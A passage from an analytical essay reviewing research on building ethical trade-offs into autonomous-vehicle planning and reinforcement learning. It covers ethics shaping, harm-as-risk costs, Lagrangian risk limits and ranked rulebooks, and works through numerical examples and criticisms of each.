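In the highway experiments, Wu and Lin simulated human drivers by writing rules and adding some randomness. In *Driving and Avoiding*, the simulated drivers first avoided hurting cats, then avoided collisions by changing lanes. The experiment shows that the program can learn a preference from examples that follow it. It provides no evidence that ordinary drivers have such a preference, or that the method could find it among distracted, hurried and careless drivers.

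Invented data is reasonable in a first test because the researchers can check whether the program has learned the rule they put in. But ethics shaping was meant to save designers from writing ethical rules, and here the designers wrote those rules into the simulated drivers. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a later review, sorts such research by who decides what is ethical, and places Wu and Lin's work among the studies in which the designer, developer or researcher decides.

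The designers also gave the program information about cats, in more than a third of its features. Without these features, the program could not have learned to avoid cats, and a designer who had never thought of cats would be unlikely to have included them. Ethics shaping might still help a designer who includes a general feature such as "object in lane" without knowing which objects matter, but the experiment didn't test that.

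The rule is also questionable. A driver who puts avoiding cats ahead of avoiding cars would crash into an occupied car to spare a cat, which is the opposite of what Germany's Ethics Commission recommends when people could be injured. Wu and Lin write that the cats represent other things on the road, such as people injured in accidents or elderly people with dementia. The order makes more sense on that interpretation, because someone lying on a highway has no protection and will probably die if a car hits them, while people in a car have seat belts and a steel frame. But the results then don't show how a car should treat an animal, and if the cats are meant literally, the simulated drivers are bad examples to learn from.

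We also can't tell whether the trained car chose to hit a cat or another car when it had to hit one of them. Wu and Lin counted cats and collisions over whole episodes, and most of those cats may have been easy to avoid. The totals would look similar whether the car dodged every cat it safely could and ran over the rest, or in rare cases hit another car to save a cat. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers would have had to count separately the moments when every available action led to hitting a cat or a car.

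Wu and Lin also did not test an obvious alternative, subtracting points for hitting a cat. They compared ethics shaping only with a reward that ignored cats, so almost any method that taught the program something about cats would have looked good. A plain penalty might have reduced the number of cats hit just as much, and anyone could have read its exchange rate directly. Vishwanath and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. Most research teams compared their methods with programs that had no ethical component, and few used the same test settings. Vishwanath and colleagues also warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' own moral judgments.

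### When most people behave badly

Using real recordings would solve the problem of invented drivers, but it would rely more heavily on the assumption that common behaviour is ethical. Many drivers exceed speed limits, and some pass cyclists with too little room. Wu and Lin argue that larger collections of data make ethical decisions clearer. More data can improve estimates of what people usually do but, as with the Moral Machine's votes, cannot establish whether they are right.

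Their formula makes matters worse by exaggerating small majorities. Suppose the recordings show twenty drivers overtaking a cyclist, of whom eleven pass close and nine leave more room. The difference between the two scores is 2, so the formula makes passing close 19 × 19, or 361, times as probable as leaving room. The human policy then gives leaving room a probability of less than 0.003. If the program leaves room more often than that, it receives a penalty, even though leaving room is more considerate.

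This happens because Wu and Lin treat each recording as evidence about a single best action. That makes sense if drivers share a goal and occasionally make mistakes, but less sense if some are more careful than others. A policy that preserved the actual proportions would give leaving room a probability of 0.45, well above any threshold close to zero. The penalty would then disappear, though the car still wouldn't learn that leaving room is better.

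Wu and Lin limit their method to rules that they believe everyone normally follows whatever their goal, such as helping the injured and not hitting animals. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) starts instead from widespread disagreement about morality. Ecoffet and Lehman train programs in simple environments to act under uncertainty about which moral theory is right, and find that this can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following one theory alone. The two approaches suit different problems. Almost everyone agrees that a driver should go round an injured cat if the next lane is empty. People disagree about how much danger the driver should accept to avoid the cat, so the recordings would contain a mixture of answers, and Wu and Lin's formula would turn that mixture into near-certainty about one of them.

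### The missing comparison

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) later adapted the milk and rescue tasks, but not the one with cats, in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*. They compared a program trained only on a plain reward for the main task with one trained on a hand-written ethical reward. They also tested two programs that first learned the main task and then received feedback, one from simulated people and the other from a language model's moral judgments.

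Their milk task has a smaller room and eleven babies. The hand-written reward added 1 point for comforting a crying baby and subtracted 1 for disturbing a sleeping one, and produced the best results. Someone who already thinks to account for the babies therefore has little reason to use a more complicated method here.

The rescue task runs for 300 steps on a five-lane road. The hand-written reward gave 400 points for each rescue and 20 for each step in which the car stayed in its lane. With this reward, the car rescued more people than any other program, but it changed lanes excessively and had many more collisions. With feedback from simulated people, it rescued about ten people on average and had about four collisions. Dubey and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to set the relative values of rewards in complicated tasks, which supports part of Wu and Lin's argument.

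The comparison isn't a direct test of ethics shaping, because the feedback program didn't use Wu and Lin's thresholds. It received points according to how likely a rule-following driver would be to take each action, and lost points for departing from the driving it had already learned. The "human" feedback again came from rules that the researchers had written, so the program's success doesn't show that real drivers would be good teachers.

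One case of reckless driving does not show that hand-written rewards fail. A car that gains 400 points for each rescue has a strong incentive to reach trapped people even if it crashes on the way, and a smaller reward might have produced a better balance. Dubey and colleagues could have tested this by training the car with several reward values and counting the rescues and collisions for each. The counts would also have shown how many extra collisions came with each additional rescue.

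## Measuring harm as risk and setting a limit

Wu and Lin's program lost 20 points for hitting a car, however hard the impact. Many later rewards also use a fixed penalty for collisions. A different team, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Reward Shaping of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated racing car with a penalty of 600 for hitting any obstacle. To make the car more careful, they raised the penalty for straying to the edge of the track from 1 to 200. In 1,000 test runs, one learning program left the track 5 times, down from 721, but another left it 769 times, down from 771. The team also increased the bonus for reaching new stretches of track and lengthened the trials, so the larger penalty may not explain all of the improvement. They call this reward risk-aware, but it doesn't depend on how fast the car hits something or who gets hurt.

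More recent methods base the penalty on risk (probability times severity), calculated separately for the car's occupants and for anyone it might hit. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) brought this calculation into reinforcement learning. It takes its harm formulas from *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), which uses them in a planner that calculates the car's path without learning from reward.

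### How hard a collision hits each party

The harm to someone in a crash depends largely on how suddenly their speed changes. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, the change in A's speed is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which they approach each other, and the fraction in front gives the lighter party the larger share of it.

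A second formula converts the change in speed into harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_a)).

This is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly at low speeds, then steeply, then levels off. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it to police-reported crashes in the United States, using the probability of at least a "serious" injury on a standard medical scale. They chose not to rank death against lifelong disability. Li and Okhrin use 4.457 for c₀ and 0.177 for c₁. The last term, c_a, adjusts for where the impact occurs, raising the harm for side impacts and lowering it for rear ones.

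Suppose an 1,800 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 mph) hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian. The pedestrian's speed changes by 1,800 / 1,875 × 10, or 9.6 metres per second, and the car's changes by 0.4. The table compares this with hitting a dog, a parked car of the same weight and a solid wall, leaving out the adjustment for the place of impact.

| What the car hits | Change in the other party's speed (m/s) | Harm to the other party | Change in the own car's speed (m/s) | Harm in the own car |
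|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 75 kg | 9.6 | 0.060 | 0.4 | 0.012 |
| Dog, 20 kg | 9.9 | Not counted | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Occupied parked car, 1,800 kg | 5.0 | 0.027 | 5.0 | 0.027 |
| Solid wall | 0 | None | 10.0 | 0.064 |

If only harm to the car's own passenger counts, hitting the pedestrian adds almost nothing to the measured harm. The 0.012 in the table is mostly an artefact of the curve, which gives 0.011 even when the speed doesn't change. A car that minimized only its own passenger's risk would take up to about a 50% chance of hitting the pedestrian to avoid a 10% chance of hitting the wall. If it also counted harm to the pedestrian, it would take at most about a 9% chance of hitting her.

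The 0.060 for the pedestrian looks low for an unprotected person hit at 22 mph. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, but Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients. A single curve assigns the same harm to a pedestrian and a belted driver for the same change in speed, so the formula accounts for the pedestrian's lower mass but not her lack of protection.

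Geisslinger and colleagues define harm as injury to people, so the dog has no value of its own here. The first formula already gives the dog's change in speed, so a designer could count harm to the dog by adding a curve for dogs and multiplying the result by a weight.

### Average, equality and the worst case

The risks calculated for each party still have to be combined into one number. Li and Okhrin do this by adding together three measures from Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, with equal weights.

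- The *average* is the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users. Geisslinger and colleagues call it the Bayes principle.
- *Equality* is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every possible pair.
- The *worst case* is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. An exponent of 1 or more reduces its influence.

In the pedestrian case, braking endangers only the pedestrian, who has a 0.10 probability of dying, while swerving gives her and the car's passenger a probability of 0.01 each and the two people in the next lane 0.03 each. If death counts as a harm of 1, the three measures have the following values, where lower is better.

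| Measure | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Average over four people | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Equality among four people | 0.050 | 0.013 |
| Average over three road users | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Equality among three road users | 0.067 | 0.013 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

The worst case is the same for both actions because someone might die either way. Swerving scores better on the other measures, and by a wider margin if the car in the next lane counts as one road user instead of two people. Li and Okhrin's formulas count it as one, and their program receives no information about how many people a vehicle holds. With a third person in that car, swerving would raise the expected number of deaths, but the calculation for road users would stay the same, as it would for a full bus.

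Equality has a less obvious fault, because a car can improve it by endangering someone who was safe. Suppose the only people on the road are a pedestrian with a risk of 0.10 and the car's own passenger with a risk of 0. If the average risk and the difference between the two risks have equal weight, the cost is 0.05 plus 0.10, or 0.15. Raising the passenger's risk to 0.10 without helping the pedestrian would lower the cost to 0.10, because the average would be 0.10 and the difference 0. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A car would seldom find a manoeuvre with exactly this effect, and the reward for good driving would usually discourage it.

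Geisslinger and colleagues also include a responsibility principle, which gives less weight to the risk to someone who caused the danger. The discount ranges from zero to just under the person's whole risk, depending on whether they broke a traffic rule, how heavy their vehicle is, and what room they had to act differently. One purpose is to keep pedestrians from stepping in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will brake.

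A modest discount on the pedestrian's risk would reverse the decision. Swerving lowers her risk by 0.09 and adds 0.07 for everyone else, so braking has the lower total once her risk counts for less than 7/9 of anyone else's. If the planner discounted her risk by a quarter because she crossed illegally, the car would brake and leave her with the 0.10 chance of death. Geisslinger and colleagues admit that the right discount needs more research, and that a careless pedestrian differs from one who is running for her life. A car would have trouble telling them apart. Li and Okhrin do not factor in responsibility.

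### A ceiling on risk

Li and Okhrin could have subtracted the combined risk from the reward, but they would then have had to decide how many points of good driving one unit of risk is worth. They set a ceiling instead. The program must find the policy with the highest expected reward, J, among those whose expected accumulated cost, D, is no greater than a cost limit, η. To solve this problem, it works with a combined score,

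J − λ (D − η),

and adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, as it learns. Each unit of cost takes λ points off the score, so λ is an exchange rate between risk and driving reward. It rises while the cost is above the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the cost is below it.

Suppose a fast policy earns 30 points of reward with a cost of 1.4, a cautious policy earns 26 with a cost of 0.5, and the limit on cost is 0.6. λ starts at 0, so the fast policy is better at first. Its cost is 0.8 over the limit, and if each update adds the excess to λ, λ reaches 4.8 after six updates. The fast policy's extra 0.9 of cost then subtracts 4.3 points, more than the 4 points it gains by driving faster, so the cautious policy becomes better. Because the cautious policy is below the limit, λ begins to fall, and after four updates the fast policy is better again. A real program changes its driving gradually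 and, if training goes well, settles between the two at a cost close to 0.6.

A large fixed penalty can teach an unskilled car to stay parked, as Knox and colleagues warned. The multiplier makes this less likely because it can start small and grow only as far as the limit requires. Setting the limit is still a moral choice, because a limit of 0.6 implies some exchange rate between risk and speed, which the designers learn only after training. The weights inside the cost set the exchange rate between a pedestrian's risk and a passenger's, and the multiplier doesn't change it.

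Once the risk is under the limit, the program does not require reducing it further. If λ has fallen to zero, training favors any increase in risk that saves a second, up to the limit. The limit also applies to the average over trips. A car with a measured risk of 0.1 on nine trips and 5.1 on the tenth averages 0.6, but the low risk on the first nine does not protect the people near it on the tenth.

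Geisslinger and colleagues apply a limit to each manoeuvre instead. Several times a second, such a planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk of each. It sets aside any path above a "maximum acceptable risk" and chooses among the rest by weighing risk against travel time and comfort. For example, it won't overtake a cyclist if passing exceeds the limit and staying behind doesn't. If every path exceeds the limit, it ignores time and comfort and minimizes a combined measure of risk. The limit protects people on the tenth trip too, as far as the estimates are right. Geisslinger and colleagues don't say what the maximum should be. They suggest today's level of safety as a first indication, think the public will demand much better, and leave the number to public debate.

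### Replaying the dangerous moments

A limit works only if the program learns which actions are dangerous, but danger is rare in ordinary traffic. Li and Okhrin found that the measured risk was close to zero at nearly every step, with occasional spikes. Their program stores past steps in a memory and learns from samples of it. If every step were equally likely to be sampled, very few of the samples would be near misses.

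They therefore made the program more likely to revisit steps that it had predicted badly. A step's priority is a weighted average of its errors in predicted reward and predicted cost, with more weight on the larger error. A routine step with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 0.1 has a priority of 0.85, with five-sixths of the weight on the reward error. A near miss with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 4 has a priority of 3.4, with four-fifths of the weight on the cost error. The program would then replay the near miss about four times as often. It makes a smaller correction each time it revisits a near miss, so that the extra replays don't teach it that near misses are common.

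In training with a cost limit of 1.0, only the complete program got under the limit. A version without the extra replay and one without a built-in memory of the preceding moments both failed. Writing a limit into the problem therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained car will stay within it.

### The test on recorded traffic

Li and Okhrin trained their programs in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested them on 75 others. Each program received the exact positions and speeds of the eight nearest vehicles and four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. It then chose a target speed and a position across the road, and ordinary control software did the steering and braking.

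The researchers tried cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. For each limit, they trained one version on the combined cost for everybody and a "selfish" version on the car's own risk alone. They also trained a standard version with no ethical cost and a version that subtracted the cost for everybody from the reward as a fixed penalty, without a limit. The table gives the average risks in the test, with the spread after the ± sign. The versions with a limit all use 0.6.

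| Version | Risk to others | Risk to the own car |
|---|---|---|
| No ethical cost | 0.398 ± 0.177 | 0.082 ± 0.054 |
| Everyone's risk, fixed penalty | 0.158 ± 0.135 | 0.045 ± 0.015 |
| Everyone's risk, limit without extra replay | 0.165 ± 0.135 | 0.049 ± 0.020 |
| Own risk only, limit with extra replay | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
| Everyone's risk, limit with extra replay | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.029 ± 0.016 |

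The best version lowered the risk to others by 82% compared with the standard one. The fixed penalty alone achieved nearly three-quarters of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from counting risk at all. A heavier penalty might have lowered the risk further, but the results include only one set of weights. Without the extra replay, the limit did no better than the penalty.

The advantage of counting everyone over counting only oneself is less certain. The difference in risk to others is 0.028, well under half of either spread. If the spreads describe variation among the 75 scenes, the difference is probably more than chance. If they describe variation among a few training runs, it could easily be noise. There is some support for the advantage in that the version that counted everyone posed less risk to others at all three limits. That risk also fell steadily as the limit tightened,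 from 0.099 to 0.088 to 0.071. Li and Okhrin write that tightening the limit had the same effect on the selfish version, but the risk they report for it rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099.

The risk values are useful for ranking the programs, but they shouldn't be read as anyone's probability of serious injury. On the harm curve, hitting a pedestrian at the simulation's top speed of 22 metres per second does a harm of about 0.34, so even a certain collision would have a lower risk value than the standard version's average of 0.398. Unless the program measured speed in other units, the reported values presumably add up several risks.

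Li and Okhrin also looked at the most dangerous moments, when a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds and the risk to others was above 0.25. The standard version had the most, and the version that counted everyone had only three isolated cases. In one scene, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard version squeezed past, while the version that counted everyone stayed behind. In another, a car turning right failed to give way to the self-driving car. The standard version hit it, and the version that counted everyone yielded. These scenes are illustrations the researchers picked, so they don't show how often such differences occur.

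These figures come from the August 2025 version. The abstract of the latest version, Li and Okhrin's *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (November 2025), reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts in two sets of tests, using five random seeds (separate training runs with different random starting points), while measures of comfort stayed within 5%. These smaller percentages don't contradict the 82%, which refers to an average of risks rather than a count of conflicts. They are still the better guide to the size of the benefit because they come from more than one set of tests.

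### Why selfish driving also protected others

The selfish car cut the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099 even though its cost function did not include them. Li and Okhrin attribute this to the car choosing smoother and safer paths for itself, which also create fewer hazards for the traffic around it. The collision formula suggests a more specific reason. When two cars of equal weight collide, both change speed by the same amount, so a car that protects its own passenger protects the other driver just as well. This protection weakens as the other party gets lighter and almost disappears for a pedestrian or a dog.

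The test can't confirm this because its figure for others combines drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. Geisslinger and colleagues separated these groups when they ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group, since most other risks were close to zero. One planner ignored risk, a selfish planner minimized only its own car's risk, and an ethical planner gave equal weight to the average risk, equality and the worst case. The selfish and ethical planners both made everyone safer than the one that ignored risk. The risk to the planner's own car was similar under both, but the ethical planner posed much less risk to other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

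The harm done in simulated accidents supported this less clearly, because the selfish and ethical planners did about the same total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues point to errors in their risk model and to the small number of accidents. They left responsibility out of the test because the simulated traffic didn't react to the car. The Munich group publishes its code on TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* page, which estimates that rerunning one planner on every scenario takes about 48 hours with ten processes in parallel.

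Selfish driving therefore seems better than driving that ignores risk but worse than driving that considers the risk to everyone. In the simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, it also left other road users in more danger than averaging did.

Li and Okhrin's selfish version was also penalized for hitting pedestrians through its ordinary reward, which, as in every other version, subtracted 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road. The cost treats all road users alike, as Li and Okhrin intended, but the reward penalizes hitting a pedestrian 1.5 times as heavily as hitting a car. It also penalizes running off an empty road more than hitting an occupied car. Because the car earns up to 0.7 points for speed at every step, about 21 steps at the desired speed offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian, which is roughly two seconds if each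 step lasts a tenth of a second. A collision also ends the trip and forfeits later rewards, but these trade-offs still resemble those Knox and colleagues found in older work.

### What the car assumes about other people

The results for pedestrians depend on how the program predicted their paths. Li and Okhrin used a trained prediction model for vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they took the path each person followed in the recording and added random uncertainty around it. The car didn't receive these paths while driving, but the cost used to train it was based on them. A real car couldn't calculate that cost in traffic because it would have to know in advance whether a pedestrian at the kerb was going to cross.

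The program's method of calculating collision probability makes this more serious. It first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap on their most likely paths. If they don't, the probability is zero. Otherwise, it calculates the probability from the distance between the two and the uncertainty of the prediction. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at the kerb and has a one in ten chance of stepping out. In the recording she stayed where she was, so a car that passes her at full speed without touching her recorded position has a risk of zero. The cost function therefore doesn't reward the car for slowing down or leaving more room. The everyday choices about speed and distance that Goodall discusses matter because people sometimes do the less likely thing, and this calculation mostly ignores those choices.

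Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues assesses every risk from the self-driving car's point of view. They say it leaves out differences in how badly a collision hurts each party and in the information each party has. The first complaint seems mistaken, since the formula assigns a pedestrian 24 times the car's change in speed. The second is fair, because a car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have established that there is enough room, while the other driver doesn't know the car is there and may move over.

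To account for this, Tolksdorf and colleagues had their planner estimate how well other people could predict the self-driving car's movements. In one simulated merge, the car sped up into a narrow gap when nearby drivers could predict its movements well. When they were less sure what it would do, it slowed down and merged behind them, where the gap was larger.

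## Ranking harms instead of weighing them

When a reward function adds up points, enough small harms can always outweigh a large one. Suppose killing a pedestrian subtracts a million points and jolting the passenger subtracts one. Killing the pedestrian then scores better than causing 1,000,001 jolts. A larger penalty for the death raises the number of jolts needed to outweigh it, but there is always such a number. Many people think no amount of discomfort, or damage to fences and paintwork, can outweigh a life.

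Instead of adding up weighted harms, a designer can rank them in strict priority. Any reduction in a higher-ranked harm then takes precedence over any increase in the harms below it. The car compares two manoeuvres by their danger to people first, and by jolts only if that danger is equal. Engineers call this a *lexicographic* order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter that differs.

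Strict priority also leaves designers with less guesswork in setting weights. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) that weights are hard to tune and depend heavily on the situation.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a flexible version of this idea, developed for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, which is owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is 0 if the car fully complies and higher for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road.

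The choice of function matters most when the car has to break the rule. If the function gives 1 for any speeding, the car has no incentive to slow down again after a brief violation, but it does if the function measures time spent above the limit. For harm to people, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. This gives the car an incentive to brake even when it can't avoid hitting someone. Uber's software lacked that incentive when its car hit Elaine Herzberg.

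A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority, though two rules can have equal rank or not be comparable. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranking rule.

Designers can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which brings back exchange rates between harms that share a rank. Censi and colleagues give an example ranking for a robotaxi with human safety at the top. If that rank covers both pedestrians and people in vehicles, the ranking doesn't determine whether the car should brake or swerve in the pedestrian case.

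*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of rules that are not comparable. Suppose a car must either hit a dog or scrape a fence. Such a rulebook ranks neither outcome above the other, so a car that always hits the dog complies as well as one that always scrapes the fence. Censi and colleagues defend such gaps as freedom over details that nobody cares about, but a dog's life is not such a detail. Germany's Ethics Commission, by contrast, ranked protecting highly developed animals above avoiding ordinary property damage.

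The order can also change how hard a car crashes. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made their planner respond as if two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second (21 mph) and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above the rest, it stayed in its lane, where the crash would be faster but the other vehicle would be to blame for driving the wrong way.

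At the time, nuTonomy's production rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. They gave "do not scare farm animals" as an example of a rule for a rare case.

### Ranking risks before the outcome is known

These rulebooks rank outcomes after the fact, but a car has to choose before it knows whether a pedestrian will step out. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, therefore gives each rule a risk measure, ρ, and a threshold, γ. For a planned path and speed, or *trajectory*, τ, the rule becomes

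r_risk(τ) = max{ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0},

where r_τ is the uncertain amount by which the car will violate the rule. Suppose the threshold is 0.002. A risk of 0.003 counts as 0.001, while risks of 0.0015 and 0.0001 both count as 0. Trajectories below the threshold are tied on that rule, and the choice between them depends on lower rules. If every trajectory exceeds the threshold, the one that exceeds it least is best on that rule.

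The risk measure turns a range of possible violations into one number. Wongpiromsarn discusses four:

- The *expected value* averages all possible violations by their probability, like the risks in the earlier sections.
- The *worst case* is the largest possible violation, however unlikely.
- *Value at risk* at 99% is the smallest amount that the violation will stay within with a probability of at least 99%.
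- *Conditional value at risk* at 99% is the average over the worst 1% of cases.

Wongpiromsarn also shows that the resulting preferences can't be circular (A better than B, B better than C and C better than A), which would leave a planner with no best choice. Each risk-aware rule still gives every trajectory a single number, so the proof for the original rulebooks applies too.

The proof shows that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose A does worse than C on some rule. Then either A does worse than B on that rule or B does worse than C, and by definition a higher rule must make up for the loss. If A beats C on the higher rule, the proof is complete. Otherwise, one of the two comparisons also has a loss on that rule, and a still higher rule must make up for it. Each step moves to a higher rule and the number of rules is finite,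 so the search must end, and it can end only at a rule on which A beats C.

Another way of ignoring small risks can make a planner's preferences circular. Suppose the planner ignores differences in risk of up to 0.001 when it compares two trajectories, and picks the faster one. Trajectory A has a risk of 0.001 and takes 30 seconds, B has a risk of 0.002 and takes 20, and C has a risk of 0.003 and takes 10. B beats A and C beats B because they are faster, but A beats C because the difference in their risks, 0.002, is too large to ignore. A fixed threshold of 0.002 on each trajectory's risk avoids this by ruling out C, and the planner then picks B because it is faster than A.

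### Pedestrians beside the lane

Wongpiromsarn illustrates the method with a car travelling at 15 metres per second (34 mph) towards a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.98 probability that nobody will step out, whatever the car does, and a 0.001 probability that someone will step out regardless. There is a 0.009 probability that someone will step out if the car slows at all, because they think it is giving way, and a 0.01 probability that someone will step out only if it brakes hard.

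The highest rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, followed by staying in the lane. Below these are keeping traffic flowing and keeping the passenger comfortable, which are not ranked against each other. If the car hits a pedestrian, the size of the violation is the square of the speed at impact.

| Trajectory | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Violation if it does | Lane | Traffic flow | Comfort |
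|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.001 | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 0.01 | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep speed, move over 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently encourages people to cross, which makes a collision ten times as likely, and it reduces the impact speed only from 15 to 13.2 metres per second. Li and Okhrin's program could not have learned this, because the pedestrians in its training followed their recorded paths whatever the car did.

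The first two trajectories rank differently under different risk measures. The other two have a collision risk of 0 under all of them.

| Risk measure for hitting a pedestrian | Keep speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99% | 22.5 | 175 |

With value at risk at 99.9% and a threshold of 0, keeping speed is best, because it violates no rule once the designer accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision. If the designer demands anything stricter than 99.9%, keeping speed fails, and the car should move over if the lane rule tolerates a deviation of one metre, or stop if it doesn't.

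Slowing gently can also come out best under the worst-case measure, if the collision threshold is at least 175 but below 225 and the lane rule doesn't tolerate the metre. This result is hard to defend, since the expected violation is nearly eight times that of keeping speed. The worst-case measure counts the slightly lower impact speed but not the extra collisions.

Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure and threshold. The method's advantage is that an engineer can explain each choice. If a rejected trajectory did better on some rule, the chosen one must have done better on another rule that ranks no lower.

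A rulebook can leave out a harm as easily as a reward function can, and the explanation can cover only the harms that have a rule. Wongpiromsarn based the example on a crash in Romania, in which a Tesla hit an oncoming car after swerving into the opposite lane to avoid someone who had fallen onto the road. The example has no oncoming car and no rule against hitting one. Under the same four rules, moving over on the Romanian road would look just as good as it does in the example.

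### When a tiny difference decides everything

Suppose a designer ranks the pedestrian's safety first and that of people in vehicles second, without thresholds. In the pedestrian case, swerving lowers her chance of death from 0.10 to 0.01, so the car swerves. It would still swerve if each of the two people in the next lane faced a 0.20 chance of death, although the expected number of deaths would then be 0.42, compared with 0.10 for braking. It would make the same choice even if swerving lowered the pedestrian's risk only from 0.10 to 0.0999.

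Strict priority was meant to stop discomfort from outweighing a life, and it is much less attractive when lives are at stake on both sides. It can be too restrictive even when only comfort and travel time are on the lower levels. Any driving creates some risk to pedestrians, so a car that put their safety first without a threshold for acceptable risk would never drive.

A threshold solves the parking problem and changes the pedestrian case. With all the original risks divided by 100, the pedestrian's chance of death is 0.001 if the car brakes and 0.0001 if it swerves. If the threshold for pedestrians is 0.002, both risks are below it and the car applies the second rule. Braking adds no risk for people in vehicles, while swerving adds a total of 0.0007, so the car brakes.

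That seems reasonable in a single encounter, but the total harm depends on how many encounters there are. In 100,000 of these milder encounters, braking would kill about 100 people and swerving about 80, the same totals as in 1,000 of the original encounters. Yet the rulebook requires swerving in the original encounters and braking in the milder ones.

The threshold also lets a tiny difference in risk decide what the car does. If braking gives the pedestrian a risk of 0.0021 and swerving gives her 0.0020, the car has to swerve, whatever happens in the next lane. A designer could soften this by adding a top-priority rule that nobody, inside or outside a vehicle, should face a risk above 0.05. In the version where the people in the next lane face 0.20 each, braking exceeds that limit by 0.05 and swerving exceeds it by 0.15, so the car brakes. In the original case, the car still swerves, because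 only braking exceeds the limit. The remedy works in these cases, but it depends on the designer's choice of 0.05.

Someone must still decide whether 0.002 is the right threshold and whether it applies to one encounter, one trip or a year of driving. If four pedestrians each face a risk of 0.0015, each risk is below the threshold, but together they add up to three times the threshold. These decisions determine how much danger to a pedestrian the car may accept for the sake of something less important, which is the kind of trade-off strict priority was meant to rule out.

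For animals, a threshold on human risk can matter more than their place in the order. Without a threshold, the car can't brake harder for a dog even on the empty road in the earlier example. If the threshold is one in 100,000 and there is no other danger to people, the car brakes harder on the empty road. It doesn't when another car is close behind, because braking harder then adds a risk of one in 10,000.

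### Ranked objectives in learning and planning

A program trained by reinforcement learning can only estimate future reward, and its estimates fluctuate during training. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that applying a strict ranking of objectives to such estimates can make a car stand still just to gain a negligible amount of clearance from an obstacle. Their program estimates a range of possible future rewards for each objective and action, and compares the whole ranges. If two actions differ by less than a set tolerance on one objective, the program uses the next objective in the ranking to choose between them.

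Suppose that standing still scores −1, 0 and 1 for clearance in bad, middling and good cases, and driving on scores −1.1, 0 and 1. Standing still scores at least as well in every case, and driving on falls short of it by about 0.03 on average. With a tolerance of 0.05, the two actions tie on clearance, so the car drives on to make progress. Comparing pairs of actions with this tolerance can produce circular preferences, but the program discards actions one objective at a time and always keeps at least one. Abouelazm and colleagues report that in the CARLA simulator, the program completed more trips, with fewer collisions and fewer departures from the road, than similar programs without the ranking.

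Another approach is to train on one objective after another, in order of priority. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the program first improves its policy on the top reward. It then improves on the second, while a Lagrange multiplier penalizes any drop in the first. Li and Okhrin also used a Lagrange multiplier for their cost limit.

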